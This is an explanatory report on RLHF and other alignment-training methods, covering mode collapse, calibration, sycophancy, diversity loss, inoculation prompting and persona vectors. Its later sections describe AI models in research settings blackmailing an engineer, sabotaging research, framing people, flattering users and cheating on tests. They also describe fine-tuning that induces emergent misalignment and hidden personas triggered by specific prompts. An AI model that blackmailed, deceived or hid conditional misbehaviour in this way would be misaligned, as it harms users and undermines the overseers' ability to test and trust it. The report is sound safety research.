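In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody has a good formula for rewarding a backflip. But a person can watch two short clips of a simulated robot and choose the one that looks more like a backflip. The team trained a network to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward. The robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

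*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains why RLHF, which first became popular for simulated robots and Atari games, also suits language models. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, which is not what its users want, and nobody can write a formula for a funny joke or a good summary. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the need for a formula by training the model to imitate good examples, but it does not specify what makes them good. RLHF tries to infer that from people's choices.

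In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used RLHF to train models to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method from one task to instructions of all kinds with InstructGPT. ChatGPT followed later that year and was trained in much the same way. Its commercial success is one reason people still dispute whether RLHF research mainly sped up AI.

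### Three stages and one objective

The standard procedure has three stages:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and a pretrained model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt, and people choose the better ones. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
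3. The fine-tuned model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The reward model usually assumes that people prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))),

where r is the score. Equal scores mean that people's choices split evenly. A gap of 0.2 means that they choose the better answer 55% of the time, and a gap of 2.2 means 90%.

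The last stage does not simply maximize the score. A reward model is only reliable on text similar to what it learned from, and a language model that moves too far from its starting point can find strange text that scores well. Training therefore maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ),

where x is the prompt, π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before this stage, and KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the two models' probabilities. The penalty weight β sets how strongly the objective discourages leaving the original model. For each prompt, the best possible solution is

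π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β ).

Suppose the original model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, A scores 0.2 higher, and the penalty weight β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4, so A's share rises to about 92%, even though a gap of 0.2 means that people prefer A only 55% of the time. If they had preferred B by the same margin, B's share would have risen from 40% to 83%. With A preferred, a β of 1 would have raised A's share only to 65%, and a β of 0.05 would have raised it to 99%.

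Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, has the same objective but trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model.

### What the first assistants gained

In InstructGPT's best-known result, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone scored between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, so part of this gain came from imitation. InstructGPT also followed instructions about code and in languages other than English, although its fine-tuning data contained few of either.

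Ouyang and colleagues also found that RLHF lowered scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, an effect known as an alignment tax. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage removed most of the decline, but raising the penalty weight did not.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, also in 2022, trained assistants to be helpful and harmless and found that the alignment tax depended on model size. The small models lost accuracy on standard tests of language and knowledge. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, gained accuracy on tests without worked examples and did about as well as before on tests with a few.

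A few examples in the prompt also show a model what kind of answer to give, so the large models probably learned more about how to answer the test questions rather than gaining new knowledge. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 fits this reading. The average score across a set of multiple-choice exams was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. Later assistants combine RLHF with so much other training that its separate contribution is harder to measure.

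### New inputs and repeated answers

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared supervised fine-tuning, full RLHF and best-of-16 sampling on LLaMA models with seven billion parameters. Best-of-16 draws 16 answers from the supervised model and returns the one with the highest reward score. It is a useful control because it uses the same human preferences as RLHF without reinforcement learning.

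The summarization models learned from about 120,000 Reddit posts, and the reward model from about 64,000 human comparisons. Kirk and colleagues then tested the models on new Reddit posts and on news articles, using GPT-4 in place of human judges. Best-of-16 did best on both, followed by RLHF and then supervised fine-tuning. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts, so RLHF gave better summaries than supervised fine-tuning on both but did not generalize better. The reward model's accuracy in predicting people's choices fell only from 75.8% on Reddit posts to 71.6% on news, where people also agree less with one another.

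RLHF did best on general instructions, ahead of best-of-16. All three methods lost about the same amount of performance on moderately unfamiliar instructions, but RLHF lost much less than the others on instructions that required several steps in sequence. This is the study's clearest sign of broader competence, though it comes from one test set.

Reinforcement learning may not be the cause. The supervised models were never trained on the human comparisons, which carry extra information about what people want, and best-of-16 made better use of that information than RLHF did on summaries. Theory offers limited help here. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the performance gap between training prompts and new ones shrinks as the number of prompts grows, but it assumes that the true reward is known and has a simple linear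 form.

To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and compared the summaries of each post in wording, in meaning and in whether they contradicted one another. RLHF made the summaries much more alike in wording and meaning, with no clear difference in contradictions. The researchers also compared one summary from each post with those of other posts. The RLHF model's summaries were again more alike, but only slightly, which suggests that the model had drifted towards one style whatever the post was about. In this second comparison, best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as those from supervised fine-tuning, so choosing answers by reward cannot fully explain the similarity. The first comparison did not include best-of-16, although selection could well make summaries of the same post more alike.

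For general instructions, initial tests found no meaningful difference in diversity between the outputs of the RLHF and supervised models. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures, which work best on short texts, missed a difference. The supervised model's outputs may also have been narrow already, because it had learned to imitate text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

### Why the objective favours a few answers

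The worked example shows how a slight preference can lead to nearly uniform outputs. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the general case. Differences in reward enter the solution through an exponential, so with a small β one answer takes almost all the probability. Even an algorithm that optimizes the objective perfectly will therefore produce a narrow model.

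Equal rewards cause a different problem. If A and B score the same, the formula keeps their odds at 60 to 40, whatever the value of β. An answer that the original model gave one time in a thousand stays rare relative to an equally good common one, and the objective adds no reward for finding it.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward narrower outputs to the goal of maximizing average reward, and describes the penalty term as merely opposing that goal. A model that always gives its highest-scoring answer gets at least as much reward, on average, as one that varies its answers, so without a penalty the goal never favors variety.

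If so, a heavier penalty should restore diversity, but when Kirk and colleagues raised β, the summaries got worse and repeated summaries of the same text became less varied. The formula describes an optimum that training may not reach in practice, so something else probably narrows outputs too. Nobody seems to have explained this result, and it is a reason not to treat the theory as a full account of real models.

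GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Their method gives good but rare answers a bonus just large enough to make each as likely as a good common answer. In the example with equal scores, B would need a bonus of 0.1 × ln(60/40), or about 0.04. They report more diversity without loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it assigns 80% probability to an answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 report compared the model before and after post-training, the training that follows pretraining, on a set of multiple-choice questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

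One would expect this from the objective. Suppose a model gives an answer 70% probability and is right 70% of the time. If training rewards the answers that look best, the probability may rise to 92% even though the model is still right only 70% of the time. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that much of the miscalibration in their RLHF models was simple overconfidence of this kind. Raising the sampling temperature to 2.5, which divides the log odds by 2.5, largely corrected it. In the example, that lowers 92% to about 73%.

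Neither result isolates the effect of human feedback, since a reward from any other source could sharpen the probabilities in the same way. Both results also concern models from 2022 and 2023, and newer models are trained differently.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Human feedback has a more direct part in it, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. If the original model agrees with probability p, RLHF changes that probability by

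p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Sycophancy rises exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀.

Suppose the original model agrees with the user 20% of the time, every answer that agrees scores 0.2 higher than every answer that corrects the user, and β is 0.1. Agreement then rises to 65%. If the model had agreed only 0.1% of the time, the same reward gap would have raised agreement to only about 0.7%. It is therefore hard to make a model sycophantic about a fact it is sure of.

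The reward gap comes from the people who compare answers. Shapira and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Strong preferences affect the reward more than weak ones, so the reward may not favour agreement even if most comparisons do. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, people choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, and in the tenth they choose the correcting answer 95% of the time. The reward will favour correction because the average log-odds do.

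To test how often real reward models favour agreement, the team added a false suggestion from the user to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic, and the effect grew with the number of answers. On the remaining prompts, it made the model less sycophantic. This is good evidence that optimization only amplifies the bias already in the reward, whether towards agreement or correction. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised model it started from.

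Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because people tend to prefer answers that share their misconceptions. They did not test this, but one well-known failure is consistent with their suspicion. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

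A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops RLHF from increasing sycophancy. In the example above, it is 0.2, which cancels the reward gap. They did not train a model with this penalty. Applying it requires a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because people often imply their beliefs instead of stating them.

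### Where the diversity goes

Modern post-training has several stages, and reinforcement learning is often not the one that removes most of the output diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) followed Olmo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after every stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

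The model has three main versions. Think learned to reason at length from text written by two other models. Instruct started from Think's first stage and then learned from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table shows how diversity changed with each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

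| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Think lost almost two thirds of its diversity through imitation alone. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the uniform style of its two teachers, and the partial recovery in Instruct, which had more varied sources, supports their explanation. DPO then removed more diversity from Instruct, which had more remaining, than from Think.

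The models in the RL-Zero row lost little diversity, but they also learned little, and a method that barely changes a model will preserve its diversity. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they solved between 50% and 61% at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for Think. When reinforcement learning came after the other stages, it could still greatly reduce diversity on particular tasks. On GSM8K, it removed 37% of the original diversity from Instruct.

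Human raters played little part in this. The supervised text and most of the preference pairs came from other language models, and the reinforcement learning used automatic checks where possible. Those models may have passed on some narrowness from their own training with human feedback, but the losses in Olmo 3 did not require anyone to rate its answers.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner case, because the model was trained on maths problems with a program checking its final answers, so human taste played no part. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, the share of harder test problems the model solved at the first attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

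They attribute this to training on problems the model can already solve. The model tries each training problem eight times. If it succeeds once, its chance of success is probably around one in eight, so it would almost certainly succeed within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't extend what the model can solve, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already finds most often. When the team trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the trained model solved a larger share of difficult test problems within 256 attempts than the original model did. The loss therefore depends a good deal on which problems are used in training and for how long.

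### Losing other points of view

A narrow default does little harm if users can get a different answer by asking for it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users still can, using everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, then instructed them to answer from the other.

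At first the models could easily choose whichever side their instructions described. As training continued, they chose the favoured side more often, both by default and when the instructions described the opposite view. The effect extended to dilemmas about work and family, which the training had left out. It took longer to appear when models answered in their own words, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

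Most failures did not look like refusals. The models could also no longer say which answer matched the opposing view. One Llama model's scores on both tasks had fallen almost to zero. After the researchers trained it to recognize the matching answers, both scores rose above 90% on new questions, and the model mostly kept its default. Some of the recovery may come from the similar wording of the two tasks.

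Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all produced this loss, and in most runs every training example favoured one side. One-sided training is therefore the cause, and human feedback matters only if it is one-sided too. Dierking and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme case and do not claim that deployed assistants are this rigid. They also tried a remedy: a developer sets how often each view should appear, and training penalizes departures from that mix. In a preliminary test, the remedy moved a model closer to the chosen mix on one cultural difference while rewards pushed the model to one side of another.

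### Variety among good answers

Bad answers can easily be diverse, so *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured diversity in a way that gives little or no credit to failures. In one experiment, models wrote 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as different only if their results differed, so changes in wording alone did not count.

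By this measure, models trained on preferences, with DPO or reinforcement learning, were more diverse than supervised models, and pretrained models were the least diverse. The preference-trained models' valid programs included more duplicates, but these models still scored highest because they produced so many more valid programs.

The scoring rule for stories shows how this can happen. For each pair of stories, it multiplies the two quality scores, each between 0 and 1, by how different the stories are. Two stories that each have a quality of 0.5 and differ by 0.8 score 0.20, while two that each have a quality of 0.9 and differ by 0.4 score 0.32. Someone who needs a few usable ideas may well prefer the second pair, but someone who wants the full range of good ideas or opinions has still lost some of that range, despite the higher score.

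The share of the lost diversity that consisted of errors depends on the task. Karouzos and colleagues compared the drop in diversity among all answers with the drop among correct ones. For one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the drop remained when they counted only correct answers, so post-training had mostly removed mistakes. The figure was around 60% for maths problems and 83% for instructions with precise format rules. On creative writing, which has no correct answers, Think and Instruct lost 63% of their diversity, yet a language model judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. The stories' wording became more varied but their content became more alike, which a user who reads only one story would not notice.

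Quality and variety can improve together, at least in current models. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters on a learned quality reward. Its score on a test of general instructions rose from 31.9% to 48.7%, but the number of truly different answers it gave to repeated questions fell from 5.28 to 2.08. When they multiplied the quality reward by a measure of how much each answer differed from the model's other answers to the same prompt, the model scored 55.2% and gave 5.49 different answers.

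The same change helped a 70-billion-parameter model. Before the training, the researchers asked it four times to name one shop for a leather wallet, and it answered "Amazon" every time. Afterwards it named three different shops in four attempts and gave a reason for each.

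## Alignment training that changes what models learn from other data

RLHF changes a model's behaviour by rewarding some of its answers. Several newer methods instead change what a model learns from a dataset without changing the dataset's answers. Interest in these methods grew after an early 2025 experiment in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad habit had very broad effects.

### Emergent misalignment

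Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests paired with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the answers did not warn about them. Although the fine-tuning data contained only code, the model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model built for programming.

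Two control datasets did not have this effect. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the same insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Insecure code alone therefore can't explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggested that the flaws imply malicious intent unless the user has asked for them for a legitimate reason.

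The insecure-code data fit at least two kinds of model, one that writes flawed code but otherwise behaves well and one that is malicious in general. No training example distinguishes them, just as the three examples in the number puzzle at the start of this report could not determine the rule's value at 0. Fine-tuning on these data made GPT-4o somewhat more malicious in general, so its inductive bias must favour broad changes of character to some extent.

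Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe one way that training could choose between such options. They treat a model as a mixture of complete ways of behaving, or policies:

π(y|x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y|x),

where wᵢ is the weight of policy i. If reinforcement learning changes only the weights, policies that earn less than the highest reward fade away. Suppose that policies i and j both earn the highest reward, r*, and that the average over the whole mixture is r̄. In their model, the logarithm of wᵢ/wⱼ then grows at the rate

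(wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − r̄).

This is positive when policy i starts with the larger weight, so its lead over an equally good policy grows. When several solutions fit the training tasks equally well, the model's existing tendencies determine which one it learns.

Barzdukas and colleagues taught a small language model two policies. One answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse. The questions were otherwise identical. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% but lowered accuracy on B questions from 40% to zero. The model could still have answered the B questions, but training had selected the policy that refused them. The researchers built both policies in by hand, so the experiment shows that such selection can happen but doesn't establish that it caused emergent misalignment.

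### Inoculation prompting

If the request determines how a model generalizes from an answer, developers can change the request. Two teams published this idea in October 2025 under the same name: Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. The method has four steps:

1. Write an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait.
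2. Add it to the prompts of the training examples that show the trait, and leave the answers unchanged.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

In one test unrelated to safety, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school maths problems, half in Spanish and half in French. On unrelated chat prompts, the model then used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish training examples, the model replied reliably in French. Adding a similar instruction to the French examples made it reply in Spanish.

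The method can also separate traits that always occur together. When every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, inoculating against Spanish produced a model that replied in English, often in capitals. GPT-4.1 learned the capitals less well than it would have without the instruction, but a smaller Qwen model did not have this problem.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Suppose a model is a mixture of a helpful assistant, with a weight of 99.9%, and a malicious one, with a weight of 0.1%. The helpful assistant writes insecure code for 1% of requests and the malicious one for 50%. By Bayes' rule, each insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so three of them raise the odds from 1:999 to about 125:1. If an instruction makes both assistants write insecure code half the time, the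 same answers leave the odds unchanged. Fine-tuning is not literally Bayesian updating, but the example shows why identical answers can have such different effects with and without the instruction.

Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, which contained insecure code, attempts to cheat on scored tasks, and odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. For insecure code, the researchers also tried a placebo instruction that closely matched the wording of an effective one but didn't mention errors in the code. The placebo did not help, so using different prompts in training and testing is not enough on its own.

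Other evidence fits the explanation less well. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning, and compared this with how well it worked as an inoculation. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, none of the instructions brought out the behaviour beforehand, yet they still worked. Small changes in wording can also make a large difference. In a test of sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

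### Better accuracy from flawed data

Wichers and colleagues also used inoculation to stop a model from relying on a misleading pattern. They trained a Llama model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 2 or lower. The test data reversed the pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly. When they told the model during training that reviews mentioning ambiance had higher ratings, then dropped this instruction afterwards, the model recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance helped much less.

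This is the same kind of problem as a model recognizing water birds by the water behind them. Importance sampling, which improved accuracy on photographs of blond men, could not have solved it because the training data contained no exceptions to sample more often. Inoculation doesn't require exceptions, but someone has to notice the misleading pattern and describe it.

In another experiment, every program in the training data passed one visible test by hard-coding the answer. With two of the four inoculation instructions, the fine-tuned model solved more problems properly than it had before fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues think it learned to follow instructions and write valid code from these examples without adopting the cheating. This gain in ordinary competence was easy to make, though, because the starting point was a base model with no training in following instructions.

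Inoculation did not significantly reduce performance on the main tasks when applied to data without the unwanted behaviour. It did make one model worse at following instructions in general, and two of the six models tested became more willing to misbehave when a user asked them to.

### Traits that return with the right prompt

An inoculated model may still have learned the unwanted trait but show it only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a dataset that gave GPT-4.1 a hidden persona. It contained 90 answers consistent with Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as the 90 answers.

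The team then added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. This suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs, as long as the model had no system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation). When the team put the training instruction back, the nine models called themselves Hitler almost every time. The harmless instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of these models but produced the persona up to 90% of the time in others. Even telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters could bring it back.

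The teaching scenario in Betley and colleagues' experiment has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on it behaved well on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost none of this misalignment. In GPT-4.1, the innocent explanation apparently confined the bad behaviour to similar contexts rather than preventing the model from learning it.

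Mixing in good data can also hide misalignment. GPT-4o fine-tuned on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, 22.3% of them were misaligned.

One possible remedy is to have the model write its own training answers under the inoculation instruction, so that the instruction already accounts for them. In GPT-4.1 trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers, this reduced misalignment from 21.6% to 11.6% under the original instruction and to zero under two similar ones. It did not help a Qwen model.

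Conditional traits are a serious safety problem because a model can pass a standard test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. They matter less for the restaurant reviews. The inoculated model relied more on ambiance when instructed to, but nobody who wants accurate ratings would give it that instruction.

### Preventative steering

Inoculation works through words, but developers can also intervene in a model's activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed this in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the method. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. An automated procedure starts from a description of the trait, collects activations from answers with and without it, and subtracts one average from the other:

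v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

Subtracting a multiple of v while the model is running suppresses the trait. Preventative steering instead adds αv, where α sets the strength, to the activations during fine-tuning and stops when training ends. If the data would normally push the activations three units along v, and steering already supplies those three units, the weights don't need to change to produce that shift.

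Chen's team measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Preventative steering caused little or no loss of ability, and less than subtracting the vector after training did, but it didn't improve ability. As with inoculation, developers have to know which trait they want to prevent.

### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Both of these methods limit what a model learns from bad examples, but models also often learn too little from good ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional scenarios that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The model could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average.

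The table shows how often it did so after further training on different datasets.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
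| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without its final revision | – | 19% |

Ten thousand examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar scenarios made only a modest difference. To get better examples, the team instructed Claude to think carefully about ethics while it wrote the answers, then deleted the instruction before training. This is the reverse of inoculation, where an instruction in the training data prompts the bad behaviour so that the weights don't have to change. Here the instruction that produced the good behaviour is missing during training, so the weights do have to change to reproduce that behaviour.

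The advice dataset was much less like the tests, because in its examples the user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it. Yet it worked as well as 28 times as much data based on scenarios similar to the tests. In the final step of producing the advice data, Claude revised each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, data on the same subject matter gave almost no benefit.

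Training on advice also carried over better to other situations. On a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests did not improve results on audit measures outside its training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

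In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably before teaching it to hold conversations. With a large set of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. This model had much less safety training than Claude Sonnet 4, so its figures are not comparable with those in the table.

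The team's explanation is that Claude's earlier safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this account. It is less clear which stories are needed, because the comparison model in the story experiment skipped the document stage. A better control would have been trained on the same number of stories without admirable AIs.

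In a later, less encouraging assessment from Anthropic, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues describe the datasets that worked best out of many they tried, whereas Lindsey describes what often happens. Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt, with 10,000 examples close to the tests, generalized poorly too. They also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewarded cheating.

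Nearly all of this evidence concerns wider safety benefits. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a model trained on giving advice learned not to blackmail anyone, which is impressive generalization, but the tests measured behaviour and knowledge of the constitution, not skill at programming or translation. Among the methods in this section, only inoculation has clear evidence that it is useful beyond safety, which comes from the experiments on languages, restaurant reviews and code.

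### The safety tax on reasoning

Researchers who measure other abilities after safety training often look for losses. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Training a model to reason made it less safe. Safety training afterwards restored its safety but weakened its reasoning. The team compared two safety datasets, and according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the one that made the model safer also reduced its ability more.

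This safety tax is the alignment tax of RLHF in another setting. *SAVeR²* (2026) attributes the whole drop in reasoning performance to safety training, but any fine-tuning on unsuitable data could weaken reasoning. A fair control would be the same model fine-tuned on equally many harmless questions, with answers of the same length and style. Subtracting the control's drop from the safety-trained model's drop would give a better estimate of how much safety itself reduces reasoning performance.

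There is some evidence that the form of the data matters. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability. The paper also lists several remedies, including training on safety examples written by an existing reasoning model and freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* instead selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that pass automatic checks.

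The strongest evidence that alignment training can avoid a large loss of capability is Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, while preserving general capability. The best methods substantially reduced every failure and largely preserved capability. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These agents were looking for methods that preserved capability, so a developer who tunes for safety alone could still lose much more of it.

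## What the cases share and where they differ

Adversarial training, DP-SGD and dropout all stop a model from relying too heavily on something, though each restricts a different thing. RLHF is harder to describe this way.

| Method | Original purpose | Makes the model less sensitive to | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Resist deliberately altered inputs | Small input changes | Features that transfer well to coarse or blurry images | Ordinary accuracy, especially on hard classes |
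| DP-SGD | Hide individual training records | Any single training example | Smaller gap between training and test results | Rare facts and small groups |
| Dropout | Reduce overfitting | Any single unit | Better accuracy on new data | Slower learning when data do not repeat |
| RLHF | Pursue goals that are hard to write down | Nothing in particular | Following many kinds of instructions | Variety and calibration |
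| Inoculation prompting | Stop a bad trait in the data from spreading | A trait the developer names | Ignoring misleading patterns | Traits that return with certain prompts |
| Training on ethical reasoning | Good behaviour in unfamiliar situations | Nothing in particular | Wider good behaviour | Unclear |

### Limiting what a model relies on

A model can rely on faint pixel patterns, on a single training example or on a single internal unit. Restricting that reliance should help if it reflected a coincidence in the training data, and hurt if it gave the model information it needed.

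A standard calculation shows how the same restriction can do both. Suppose a feature's true effect on the answer is b, and a model estimates this effect from limited data, with an error of variance v. If training shrinks the estimate to a fraction c of its size, the expected squared error becomes

(1 − c)²b² + c²v.

With v = 0.1, halving the estimate changes the error from 0.1 to 0.275 for a strong effect (b = 1) and to 0.0275 for a weak effect (b = 0.1).

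Most of the results fit this account. Robust features helped in classifying enlarged CIFAR images, which lack fine detail, but hurt in classifying bird species, which differ in fine detail. Differentially private training limits the influence of mislabelled examples, but also of rare, correctly labelled ones. Dropout helps when the model sees the same data repeatedly and hurts when every batch is new.

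The formula applies equally well to weight decay, which has nothing to do with safety, so it explains why regularization can help but not why a safety technique should be an especially good regularizer. That would be true only if whatever an attacker could exploit also failed on new data, and often it doesn't. Ilyas and colleagues found that imperceptible patterns that attackers can exploit also predict the labels of new test images, and in Feldman's theory the records that a private model must not memorize are sometimes the only source of a useful fact.

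Adversarial training and differential privacy guard against the worst case, whereas accuracy depends mostly on typical cases. Both methods therefore tend to restrict a model more than is best for accuracy. This may be why small amounts of adversarial perturbation or gradient noise sometimes raised accuracy while larger amounts lowered it.

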